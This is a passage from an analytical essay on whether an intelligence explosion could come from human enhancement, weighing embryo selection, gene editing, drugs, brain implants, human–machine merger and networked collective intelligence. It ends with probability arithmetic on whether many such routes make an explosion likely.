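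The loop would lead to what Pearce calls full-spectrum superintelligence. This includes the abstract reasoning that IQ tests measure, but also a deep understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, and the ability to explore unfamiliar kinds of consciousness, such as what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. He expects such a mind to be kind. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people may feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own would have little reason to cause any. However, this makes kindness almost part of the definition of superintelligence, and it doesn't show that people who edited themselves for intelligence would become kind.

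### Why Pearce doubts that digital computers could get there

Someone watching a red ball roll past sees one moving red object, although different parts of the brain process its colour, shape and motion. The binding problem is the question of how the brain combines them. Pearce argues that separate neurons passing signals can't explain it, any more than the population of China would become a single mind by communicating with each other. He conjectures that the brain achieves this unity through quantum coherence, in which many particles behave as one system. An ordinary digital computer doesn't work that way, so he concludes that it can't have a unified experience, however fast it runs. He thinks uploading would fail for the same reason.

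In a later paper, *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) argues that a system with no experiences could not understand experience. He says calling such a system generally intelligent would be like calling someone intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic.

Pearce admits that his view of the brain is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that quantum coherence in the brain breaks down within about 10^-13 seconds, roughly a ten-billionth of the time a neuron takes to fire. Pearce replies that conscious experience might consist of a rapid series of these brief states, and he says that laboratory experiments could prove him wrong. He also concedes that his case that biological minds are superior isn't decisive.

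Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, a machine or an emulation without experiences could still start an intelligence explosion. He accepts that faster computers will speed up abstract reasoning, which he calls indispensable to mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, the fields a machine would draw on to design a better machine. His argument is more convincing for tasks such as finding out how a new drug affects someone's experience, where a machine without experiences would have to rely on human reports.

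Pearce also tied fluent language and an understanding of other people's motives to consciousness. Language models now discuss people's motives fluently. Either they are conscious, or these abilities don't require consciousness, and both possibilities would damage his case.

### How much embryo selection could add

People can already choose between embryos, although they can't yet redesign their own brains. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can then take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA to calculate the embryo's polygenic score, and transfer the embryo with the highest score. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, which researchers find by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling. *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)*, by nayafia, dates the first commercial polygenic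 tests of embryos to 2019.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much such a choice might add to a child's IQ. They assumed that the predicted scores of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, half that of the general population. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, their table gives an average gain of 11.5 points for taking the best of ten embryos instead of one at random. With the same spread, the average gain grows slowly as the number of embryos rises:

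| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

A couple would need a thousand embryos to roughly double the gain from choosing the best of ten, because very high scores are rare and each additional embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far.

The gain also depends on how well the score predicts intelligence:

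gain = k × 15 × √(v/2)

Here v is the share of the differences in people's test results that the score predicts, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves v because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as unrelated people. The number k depends on the number of embryos and is about 1.54 for ten. Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a score that predicts half of the differences, far more than any real score predicted at the time.

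Later estimates are lower mainly because they use a smaller v, the share of differences in test results that the score explains. The pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common genetic variants could explain about a third of these differences, so selecting with even a perfect score based on them would gain about 9 points. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a large study of siblings that put that share at 14%, which gives a gain of about 6 points. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used a real score and found a gain of about 3 points.

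| Estimate | Share of differences predicted | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, existing score | 4.3% | 3 points |

Most couples would gain less than this. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, which lowers Karavani and colleagues' estimate from 3 points to about 2.5. Some embryos also die during freezing, fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so parents often can't have a child from the embryo with the highest score. When Gwern included these losses, using records from two groups of patients and the best score available in 2016, the average gain was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

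### What researchers have measured

None of these gains was measured in children whose parents chose them by score. Karavani and colleagues had DNA and cognitive test results for 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples, simulated ten children for each couple, and compared the highest predicted IQ among the ten with their average. Across couples, the gain ranged from 1 to 7 points.

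The researchers could check the method against real children only for height, where their genetic score predicted about a quarter of the differences between people. Among large families with grown children, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only 25%. Predictions of IQ would be even less reliable. Even a score that captured every genetic influence would leave a range of roughly 13 to 19 IQ points on either side of the prediction, because chance and upbringing also matter.

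The score may also reflect associations that don't help in choosing an embryo. Suppose a variant is more common in families with educated parents and many books. A study of unrelated people will link it to high test scores, even if it does nothing to the brain. But a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so choosing one for that variant would achieve nothing. This is why Gusev relies on comparisons between siblings. For years of schooling, those comparisons gave a much lower v of 4%, and an estimated gain of about ten months from choosing the best of ten embryos.

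An intelligence explosion needs the ability to make discoveries, which schooling and test results measure only indirectly. A child who stays in school ten months longer may be more intelligent, or just more patient. Gusev also notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the results differ by 8 points on average, which is more than his upper limit for the gain from choosing among ten embryos.

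### The companies selling it

According to Gusev, the company Orchid already scores embryos for conditions such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Another company, Herasight, offers estimates of their intelligence. A reader of the online magazine Aporia commented that Herasight's calculator showed a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming the chosen one always implants.

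For a gain of 7 IQ points, a genetic score would have to predict about 18% of the differences in test results. Gusev gives about 5% for the best published score and 14% as the maximum for any score of this kind. Testing error might explain part of the gap, because a short IQ test is noisy and a genetic score will predict a person's underlying ability better than it predicts one test result. A company can reasonably correct for this, but the 7 points are then a gain in statistically inferred ability for children who don't yet exist.

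Critics had objected well before this, when an American company began offering embryo scores that included intelligence. Birney (2019), in *Why embryo selection for polygenic traits is wrong*, wrote that no laboratory should take such a step without broad public agreement. He also thought it was wrong to assume that the usual ways of assessing these scores would carry over to safe and effective embryo selection.

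The evidence needed to answer Birney's scientific objection is still missing. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and says most of the data comes from modelling rather than clinical results. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined polygenic scores for breast cancer in real families and embryos. The differences between embryos were usually modest, and the scores worked less well among relatives than in the general population. The paper advised against using the scores on their own in routine care.

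### How fast selection could raise intelligence

Small average gains in IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 3 points, nearly twice as many people would score above 145, a level that about one person in 740 reaches now. A gain of 11.5 points would raise the number more than ninefold. But these figures assume that every parent uses IVF, and Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of people in the United States ever would. At 10% use, a 3-point gain would raise the number of people above 145 by only about 9%. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* likewise predicts "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years from selection alone.

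The bigger obstacle to an explosion is the length of a human generation. A child selected this year would not begin research for about 25 years, and the children who benefited from any better method they discovered would need another 25 years to grow up. A gain of 3 points every 25 years is 1.2 points a decade, and Gusev's upper limit of 6 points would be 2.4. Both are slower than the Flynn effect, a rise in average test results that happened without any selection. *SRG 4*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives that rise as about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

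Shulman and Bostrom described a way to avoid the wait. In repeated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn the cells into eggs and sperm within about six months. It would combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos and choose again, so several generations of selection could take place before anyone was born.

Selecting embryos over several generations gains much more per embryo than selecting once from a large number. Suppose a laboratory starts with eight donors, pairs them up, makes ten embryos from each pair and selects the best of each ten. It pairs the four selected embryos, makes ten more from each of those two pairs, and then does the same with the best two. With Shulman and Bostrom's spread, these three rounds and 70 embryos would give up to about 34 points, compared with 24 for a single selection from 1,000. With a score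 like the one Karavani and colleagues used, the three rounds would give about 9 or 10 points.

The child in this example would have parents and grandparents who were never more than embryos, and would be only as closely related to each donor as to a great-grandparent. Many couples might not want that. Shulman and Bostrom mention this drawback and point out that using fewer donors would increase the harm from inbreeding.

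The method also doesn't exist yet for people. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the main obstacle as producing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Gwern guessed that a full programme might cost $1 million to $100 million and would be more than a decade away, but cautioned that progress in this field follows no clear trend.

Even if the laboratory stage took only a year or two, the final child would still have to grow up. Suppose each generation needs 25 years to reach working age, and the first enhanced researchers then take five years to find the next big improvement. If each later generation finds its improvement in half the time the previous one took, the first four cycles last 30, 27.5, 26.3 and 25.6 years, or more than a century in total. The pace soon stops rising because, as with chip factories, smarter designers can't remove the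 delay. Repeated selection might produce some extraordinarily able people, but it would not by itself lead to a runaway. The delay is also a problem for anyone who hopes to enhance humans before someone builds a superintelligent AI.

### Whether the gains run out

In 1998 Robin Hanson objected that getting smarter may become harder at each step, and he gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so later lessons add less, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. He also pointed to the Flynn effect, in which each generation did better on IQ tests than its parents, but scores rose steadily instead of accelerating. Computers made engineers far more productive, but chips didn't improve any faster because designing them had become harder.

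These examples show that smarter people don't automatically bring faster progress. They are weaker evidence about genetic selection, since nobody was using one rise in test scores to produce the next. Selection also differs from research because a laboratory could repeat the same procedure many times without a new idea for each round.

Repeated selection could keep raising intelligence for a long time before it used up the existing genetic variation. In a simplified model, 1,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies of each variant, or 2,000 in all, and about two thirds of people have between 978 and 1,022 helpful copies. Someone with 2,000 helpful copies would be almost 45 standard deviations above the average, even though each helpful version is already common in the population. Real variants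 differ in frequency and in the size of their effects, which lowers the limit, but it would still be far above anyone who has ever lived. Gwern concludes that repeated selection could raise a trait by many standard deviations.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up. A variant that helps slightly in an ordinary brain might do nothing, or cause harm, alongside 1,500 others. Nobody has studied people with such combinations, because no such people exist. IQ scores that high would also mean little, since the scale compares people with each other and no test could rank someone so far beyond everyone else.

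Hanson's objection might still apply in a different form. A polygenic score often relies on markers, stretches of DNA that have no effect themselves but usually sit close to a variant that does. Each round of selection reshuffles the DNA and can separate the two, so the score would gradually become less accurate. It might stop being useful before the genetic variation runs out, which might take dozens of rounds. To correct the score, researchers would need test results from people with the new combinations of genes, which means waiting for those people to grow up.

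### Drugs

Drugs avoid the wait for a new generation, because an adult can take one and work better the same day. Pearce gives them only a minor part in his loop, because their effects wear off and, he says, any benefits don't accumulate, whereas an altered gene stays in place. He values them mostly as a way of exploring unusual states of consciousness. This is a little too dismissive, because a chemist who discovered a better drug while taking an earlier one would still have the discovery after the earlier drug wore off.

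The size of the effect is a more serious limit. Bostrom pointed out that a safe, cheap drug that improved thinking by 1% would be worth having. If all of the world's ten million or so scientists benefited, science would advance about as much as if there were 100,000 more of them. But this would be a small, one-time gain rather than a continuing acceleration. Doubling scientists' output would take about 70 such drugs, and their effects would have to multiply without interfering with each other. The effects of two drugs that act on the same chemical signal in the brain probably wouldn't multiply this way.

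Even a few IQ points from a single substance would be a striking result. *SRG 4* mentions that Gwern would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people an extra 3 points. That was a guess, not a trial result. Karavani and colleagues predicted a gain of about the same size from choosing among ten embryos.

### Editing genes

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it can add variants that neither parent has. Children have already been born from edited embryos, as Karavani and colleagues noted in 2019. But those edits weren't meant to raise intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a clinic would need 100 edits to gain 10 points, and each would carry some risk of damaging the embryo. In his survey of the field as of 2016 and 2017, Gwern judged that editors could make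 no more than a few different changes at once.

Editing embryos also requires more knowledge than choosing among them. A clinic can choose embryos by a genetic marker that sits near a useful variant, because an embryo usually inherits both, but changing the marker would do nothing. Researchers would have to find the variants that affect the brain, most of which they haven't identified.

Edited embryos would still take 20 years or more to grow up, so Pearce's explosion depends on editing adults, which is much harder. The new genes would have to reach billions of neurons throughout the brain. Many of the genes that influence intelligence also probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult brain might have little effect.

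Mice given extra copies of a gene called NR2B learned faster but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then alters a second gene to dull the pain. That edit could have its own side effects, which might require a third, and he acknowledges that the number of things to consider would grow very quickly.

He also accepts that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades, and that ethics committees would probably refuse to approve most of them. He answers that biohackers would go ahead without permission, as people already do with unlicensed drugs. This would save time, but the loop depends on learning which edits work. A simple trial would need about 3,500 people with the edit and 3,500 without it to reliably detect a gain of one IQ point. One person experimenting alone couldn't tell such a gain from the ordinary difference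 between two test scores.

A gain of 15 points would be much easier to detect, requiring only about 16 people in each group. Pearce's loop is therefore most plausible if some single changes have very large effects, but none of the common variants that people already carry has an effect that large. Without such changes, biohackers would have to rely on the simulations in the first step of his loop to tell a good edit from a useless one. Those simulations would have to predict how a change in DNA affects a whole brain's ability to think, and researchers don't yet have a convincing simulation of even a worm.

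## Linking people to computers and to one another

Pearce's biohackers would have to change how their brains work, but a person can also become more capable by connecting an ordinary brain to a computer, an AI system or millions of other people. Vinge treated all these connections as a single route, intelligence amplification. He counted any improvement in how people find or share information, so both a better search engine and an implant that sent search results straight to the brain would qualify.

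### Vinge's case for amplification

In 1993 Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". As he saw it, AI researchers had to work out what human intelligence is and then build a machine with all of it. Amplification starts with a person who already has sight, language and common sense, so it needs to add only what people lack. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

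This argument now looks weaker. AI researchers did not have to understand human intelligence first, because large networks trained on text learned to use language without anyone working out how people do it. A working brain may also be hard to extend. As with emulation, engineers could have a complete working mind and still not know what to change.

Vinge suggested several projects for computer scientists, including mobile access to computers, software to help teams work together, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Phones have since given billions of people mobile access, which changed how they work and talk but did not start an intelligence explosion. For decades, engineers have also used computers to design better computers, but as Hanson noted, chips did not improve faster as a result.

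Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, since people would take part in whatever followed, but he ended up unsure. He thought enhancing a few individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that had evolved through deadly competition. In 2010 he still doubted that a sudden, extreme form of amplification would be especially safe, but noted that amplification could also happen gradually.

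### What happened to chess teams

Chess is a good test of Vinge's idea because it is easy to tell who plays better. When he proposed the tournaments, programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wondered whether a person using a program could play better than the program alone. For a while, people could. In an open online tournament in 2005, teams of people and computers did better than strong programs playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers rather than their skill at chess.

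The team's advantage over the program alone did not last, because programs kept improving. The best ones now play so much better than any person that a human partner can add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games end in draws. The draws are weak evidence on their own, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, and a team slightly better than its program might have no way to show it. But an intelligence explosion would require the team's advantage to grow rather than shrink as it has.

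People may stay useful in research for longer than they did in chess. The rules of chess define winning, but people had to choose the problem when Anthropic's agents carried out a research project. Vinge paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin as expecting a similar division of labour, in which computers act as an extra layer of the brain and supply processing power while the human part supplies desires and goals. Most of the improvement would then happen in the computers, so a person who set goals for an ever more capable AI would be taking part in an intelligence explosion in AI.

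### How a brain implant works

A closer connection to computers might give people a larger share of the improvement. The closest connections engineers have built are brain implants, which record from neurons through electrodes. These thin conductors pick up the small change in voltage when a nearby neuron fires.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant that turns attempted speech into text. Its user was a man in his forties who was paralysed and very hard to understand because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tried to speak, a computer measured the activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. A neural network converted these measurements into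 probabilities for each sound of English, and a language model picked the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The computer could then read the sentence aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice.

The implant detects attempts to move the mouth, not thoughts. The man still had to decide what to say and try to say it before the system could decode it.

Electrodes can also send signals into the brain. A short pulse of current makes nearby neurons fire, and in the area that handles touch this produces a feeling of touch. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who together received more than 170 million such pulses, each over a period of two to ten years. The pulses still produced a sense of touch in the person followed for ten years, although on average people needed slightly more current each year to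 feel anything.

Sending knowledge into a brain would be far harder. In Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 report, a biomedical engineer suggested that chips might one day let people upload expertise instantly, but a researcher on brain-controlled limbs said nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories. To give someone a new skill this way, engineers would have to know which connections to change in that particular brain. People who want to emulate brains need much of the same knowledge and don't yet have it.

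### What the trials achieved

The man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. Over nearly two years he produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. The system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to say set sentences aloud, and 96.5% right at about 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently. It was less accurate in his own conversations, where 53% of sentences came out exactly as he intended. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

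Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that lets people type by trying to move their paralysed fingers as if they were using a keyboard. One of its two users reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes a wireless implant, and 21 people had one by January 2026. Some of them typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's announcements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for 140 words a minute in its speech trial.

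Some earlier speech implants were faster than the one the man with ALS used. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists one that reached 62 words a minute, and another that reached 78 with a vocabulary of only about a thousand words. All of them are well below the speed of ordinary conversation:

| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse, used by the man with ALS before his implant | 6 |
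| Attempted finger movements (Brown University) | up to 22 |
| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink, from Tesla Mag) | up to 40 |
| Attempted speech (Card and colleagues) | 56 on average |
| Natural conversation | 160 |

Implants come closer to normal performance in moving a cursor. Researchers measure this in bits per second, a score that combines speed, accuracy and the number of possible targets. The man with ALS reached 2.9. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse scores 8 to 10, and that one of its users passed 10 in his first week.

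The best of three users in a 2017 study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. If the tests are comparable, the best result has risen a little less than threefold since 2017. That is good progress for a medical device but much slower than the growth in AI over the same period.

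### Complications and wear

The best long-term safety data come from BrainGate, a series of trials in which a cable passes through the skin to electrodes in the brain. Xing and colleagues report 68 problems related to the device among 14 people over a combined 33 years or so, which is roughly two per person per year. About half were skin irritation or similar changes around the wound or the connector. Six of the 68 were serious. Nobody had a device-related infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment.

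The Stentrode can be implanted without opening the skull. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, describes how doctors thread it through a vein to a large blood vessel beside the brain area that controls movement, where its 16 electrodes record from inside the vessel. Xing and colleagues report that in a four-person trial, scans found no blocked vessels after a year. However, 16 electrodes outside the brain tissue can't pick out individual neurons as well as 256 electrodes inside it.

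Implants can also stop working well. Some of the fine threads that carry Neuralink's electrodes pulled back from the first patient's brain, and Popular Science reports that only 10–15% of his electrodes were working in 2024. Tesla Mag reports that after the company made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 users. Neuralink claims it has had no serious adverse events related to the device. In the Netherlands, a woman used a different implant at home for almost seven years before her control of it became unreliable. For more than three of those years, she had no other way to start a conversation.

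A person who can't speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy engineer would be undergoing brain surgery to replace a working connection between brain and hands with a worse one.

### Why restoring speech is not the same as better thinking

The man with ALS could communicate about nine times as fast with his implant as with his head-controlled mouse. A healthy person who spoke only through the same system would slow to about a third of normal speed. But the man did better with an eye tracker on a test with large targets on a screen, scoring 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 with the implant.

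Future implants may well be faster than ordinary speech, but this might do little for research. An engineer who typed 2,000 words of instructions to AI agents each day, at 40 words a minute, would spend 50 minutes typing. An implant that worked at 160 words a minute would reduce this to 12.5 minutes, saving about 8% of an eight-hour day. One that sent the instructions instantly would save about 10%. The engineer would spend the rest of the day deciding what to ask for and checking whether the answers were right.

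The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister made a more general objection in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people process only about 10 bits per second in activities as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the bottleneck is the brain's own processing, and a faster connection would add little. Conversation at 160 words a minute already carries about 13 bits per second, assuming roughly one bit of information per letter, as in written English.

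Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims that the company's implant can carry more than 200 bits per second. This benchmark tests only the device, so it doesn't show that a person could make decisions fast enough to use that capacity.

Zheng and Meister's figure measures what people manage to do with their thoughts, while billions of neurons are active at once. An implant that could read some of that activity before the brain reduced it to a single sentence might carry much more information. But engineers would need to interpret thoughts that the person had not yet put into words, which is much harder than interpreting attempted speech, where they know what sounds to look for.

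Vinge estimated that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. But the eyes already use that path, so a good screen can deliver much of the same information without surgery. Adding a new path would be far harder. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed starting with animals. If people needed implants from before birth, each new model would take a generation to reach adults, as with genetic enhancement.

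Adults also need time to learn. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the faster of the two typists started at 30–40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice, while the basic design of the decoding software stayed the same.

An explosion driven by interfaces would need engineers with implants to design better implants, sooner each time. They could update the software quickly, helped by AI decoders trained on recordings from many brains. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes one that learned from more than 30 monkeys and humans. Surgery, safety trials and learning to use the new device would still take months or years. Even without these delays, each new implant would speed up research only to the extent that the connection between brain and computer had been slowing the engineers down.

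### Kurzweil's merger with machines

Kurzweil expects people to get around the brain's limits by moving more of their thinking into machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that implants would gradually add nonbiological intelligence to people's brains until human and machine intelligence had merged. He expects this merger to produce the singularity in 2045. The superintelligence would be part of the person, so the person would not have to send it questions at 10 bits per second.

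This would need a far closer connection than any present implant provides. Zorpette and Horgan reported in 2008 that people who expected a merger admitted existing interfaces were not good enough and hoped for nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain and record or alter its neurons. Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would be able to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for them to move through. In the 2026 trials, surgeons were still inserting fixed electrodes, and 256 electrodes can record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

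Musk also thinks that humans and machines will become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. In November 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, an AI agent, so that a man who had lost his speech could tell the agent to do things on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that only one person had tried this and that the company had published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. The connection could greatly help someone in the man's position, but anyone who can type can give an agent the same commands, and the agent does the work in both cases.

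The human part of a merged mind could also hold it back. Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 hours, of which the machine part works for 80 and the biological part spends 20 understanding the results and deciding what to do next. If the machine part halves its time in each round, the next three rounds take 60, 40 and 30 hours. No round can take less than 20 hours, so the pace can never exceed five times what it was at the start. The merged mind could go faster by leaving those decisions to its machine part, but then the machine would be improving itself without the brain's help.

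### The Internet and Digital Gaia

Vinge's other two forms of amplification don't require surgery. In the Internet scenario, as he defined it in 2008, humanity, together with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In Digital Gaia, the network of small processors built into everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

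Vinge saw an early sign of the Internet scenario in Usenet, a system of online discussion groups. In 1993 he thought computer systems would break down under their own complexity without the help administrators gave each other there. This was a small feedback loop, because people used the network to solve the problems of running it, and the network could then grow and bring in more people who could help.

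That kind of growth has a limit. Vinge noted in 2010 that the human side of the network contains only a few billion people, however good their connections, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If half of all people were online, connecting the other half could double the number of human minds in the network only once.

Human reading speed is a tighter limit. In a network of a million people who each write 100 words a day, someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would see about 0.1% of what the others wrote. Ranking and summaries help by selecting and shortening what each person sees, but a person still has to understand it. As the network gets better at selecting and summarising, more of its thinking happens in the machines.

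Digital Gaia avoids this limit, because the devices can exchange data without waiting for anyone to read it. Vinge expected it to be harder to deny than a superhuman Internet, because the everyday world would become so strange. He recommended the novels of Karl Schroeder. In one of them, specks of dust evolve an aircraft on the spot when someone asks for one.

To start an explosion, the devices would have to improve themselves. They could rewrite their own software, which would be the software loop on a very large number of small processors. A data centre would probably do this better, since its chips can exchange data much faster than scattered devices. The devices could also design their replacements, but then someone would have to manufacture and install them. Digital Gaia would therefore mostly be AI running on scattered devices instead of in a data centre. It would not be limited by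 how fast people read, but it would have the same delays as the hardware loops.

### Whether groups can be more intelligent than people

It isn't obvious how anyone would recognise a superhuman network. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network. Norvig said it had not, but they had no agreed test for such a mind. Doing something no single person could do, such as designing a modern chip, is too low a standard. Large organisations did comparable things long before the internet without causing an intelligence explosion.

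In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure the intelligence of groups by giving 699 people, in groups of two to five, a wide range of tasks. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, just as individuals do on the different parts of an IQ test. This ability had little to do with the average intelligence of the members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking more equally. If this is right, better ways of running a discussion could make a group more intelligent without changing anyone's brain. In 1993 Vinge had similarly suggested designing rules and software that would keep a team focused and stop personal pride from getting in the way of expertise.

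Later studies have disagreed. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and found no benefit from taking turns more equally. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants. They again found a general ability, and how well a group worked together predicted that ability better than its members' skill did. The combined study is much larger, but several of its authors had helped to develop the original idea, so the disagreement is not settled.

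Even if Woolley and her colleagues are right, a small group that works well together is very different from a superhuman mind. Their measure compares groups with other groups and doesn't show that a group can outthink its best member. A better test of the Internet scenario would give the same hard problems to individuals and to networks of different sizes, to see whether performance kept improving as networks grew. Evidence of an explosion would also have to show networks finding better ways to organise themselves, with each improvement helping them find the next one sooner.

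### An explosion spread over many agents

AI agents could make large networks think much faster. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that the next explosion will be social rather than produce a single, godlike mind. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for people to think together, such as language, and not from better individual brains. They expect the next leap to come from many people and AI agents working in changing combinations.

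Evans and his colleagues' claim is about where the intelligence comes from. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill address who would control it, and expect many companies or countries to share control of a full-stack explosion. Those companies could compete without forming anything like a group mind.

History partly supports them, since human progress has sped up enormously without faster brains. But the new methods behind that progress took centuries or more to spread, because people had to learn each one from other people. AI agents can read everything the others write, and a company can give a million of them a better method in a single day. But a million agents may bring less variety than a million people would, because many would be copies of a few models and tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more copies might then improve the group's answers very little.

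The feedback loop would be in how the network organises itself. If the agents found a better way to divide up work or check results, they could use it to look for the next improvement. People would slow this down wherever the agents needed their approval. If a committee met once a week to approve one change, the network could reorganise itself at most 52 times a year, however quickly the agents worked. The network's owners could let the agents approve their own changes, but people would then no longer be part of the loop making the network more intelligent.

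## Whether many routes make an explosion likely

If an intelligence explosion could start in any of several ways, it would fail to happen only if all of them failed. This was part of why Vinge was confident in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The economist James Miller (2012) covers self-improving AI, brain emulation, genetic engineering and drugs in *Singularity rising*. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, he thinks it unlikely that so many paths will all fail. If computers never become intelligent enough, for example, biologists may still learn how to produce a society of Einsteins. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research group in California, made a similar argument.

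### The arithmetic

Suppose four routes each have a 30% chance of leading to an explosion, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how several routes that are each unlikely to succeed could together make an explosion probable.

The result is very different if the routes can all fail for the same reason. Suppose they depend on one condition that has a 50% chance of being true. Each route has a 60% chance of success if the condition is true and no chance if it is false, so each still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or about 49%. Adding more routes hardly helps:

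| Number of routes, each with a 30% chance | Independent routes | Routes that share one condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, no number of routes can raise the total above 50%, the chance that the condition is true.

A shared condition also changes what people should conclude from a failure. If the routes are independent, the fourth still has a 30% chance after three have failed. If they share the condition, three failures suggest that the condition is false, and the fourth route's chance falls below 4%. Trying another route, as the transhumanist FAQ recommends, makes sense only if the obstacle is specific to the route that failed.

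A route that doesn't need the condition can add more to the total probability than many that do. If three routes share the condition and the fourth is independent, the total is 63%, up from 49% when all four share it. Miller's example of turning to biology if computers fail is therefore a good one, provided that biology has a 30% chance.

In his review *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, Hanson observes that Miller is confident one route will eventually succeed but never says which ones he thinks likely. That combination is awkward because, to be 95% sure that at least one of four equally promising, independent routes will succeed, someone would have to give each about a 53% chance. If the routes all depended on the same condition, they would also have to be at least 95% sure that the condition would be met.

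Confidence that one of the many routes will lead to an explosion is easier to defend over a few centuries than over a few decades. Selecting embryos for several generations might produce extraordinary people in the twenty-second century, but it adds nothing to the chance of an explosion by 2030.

### What the routes have in common

At least four conditions matter to most of the routes:

1. Intelligence can rise far above the human level.
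2. Each gain in ability makes the next one affordable.
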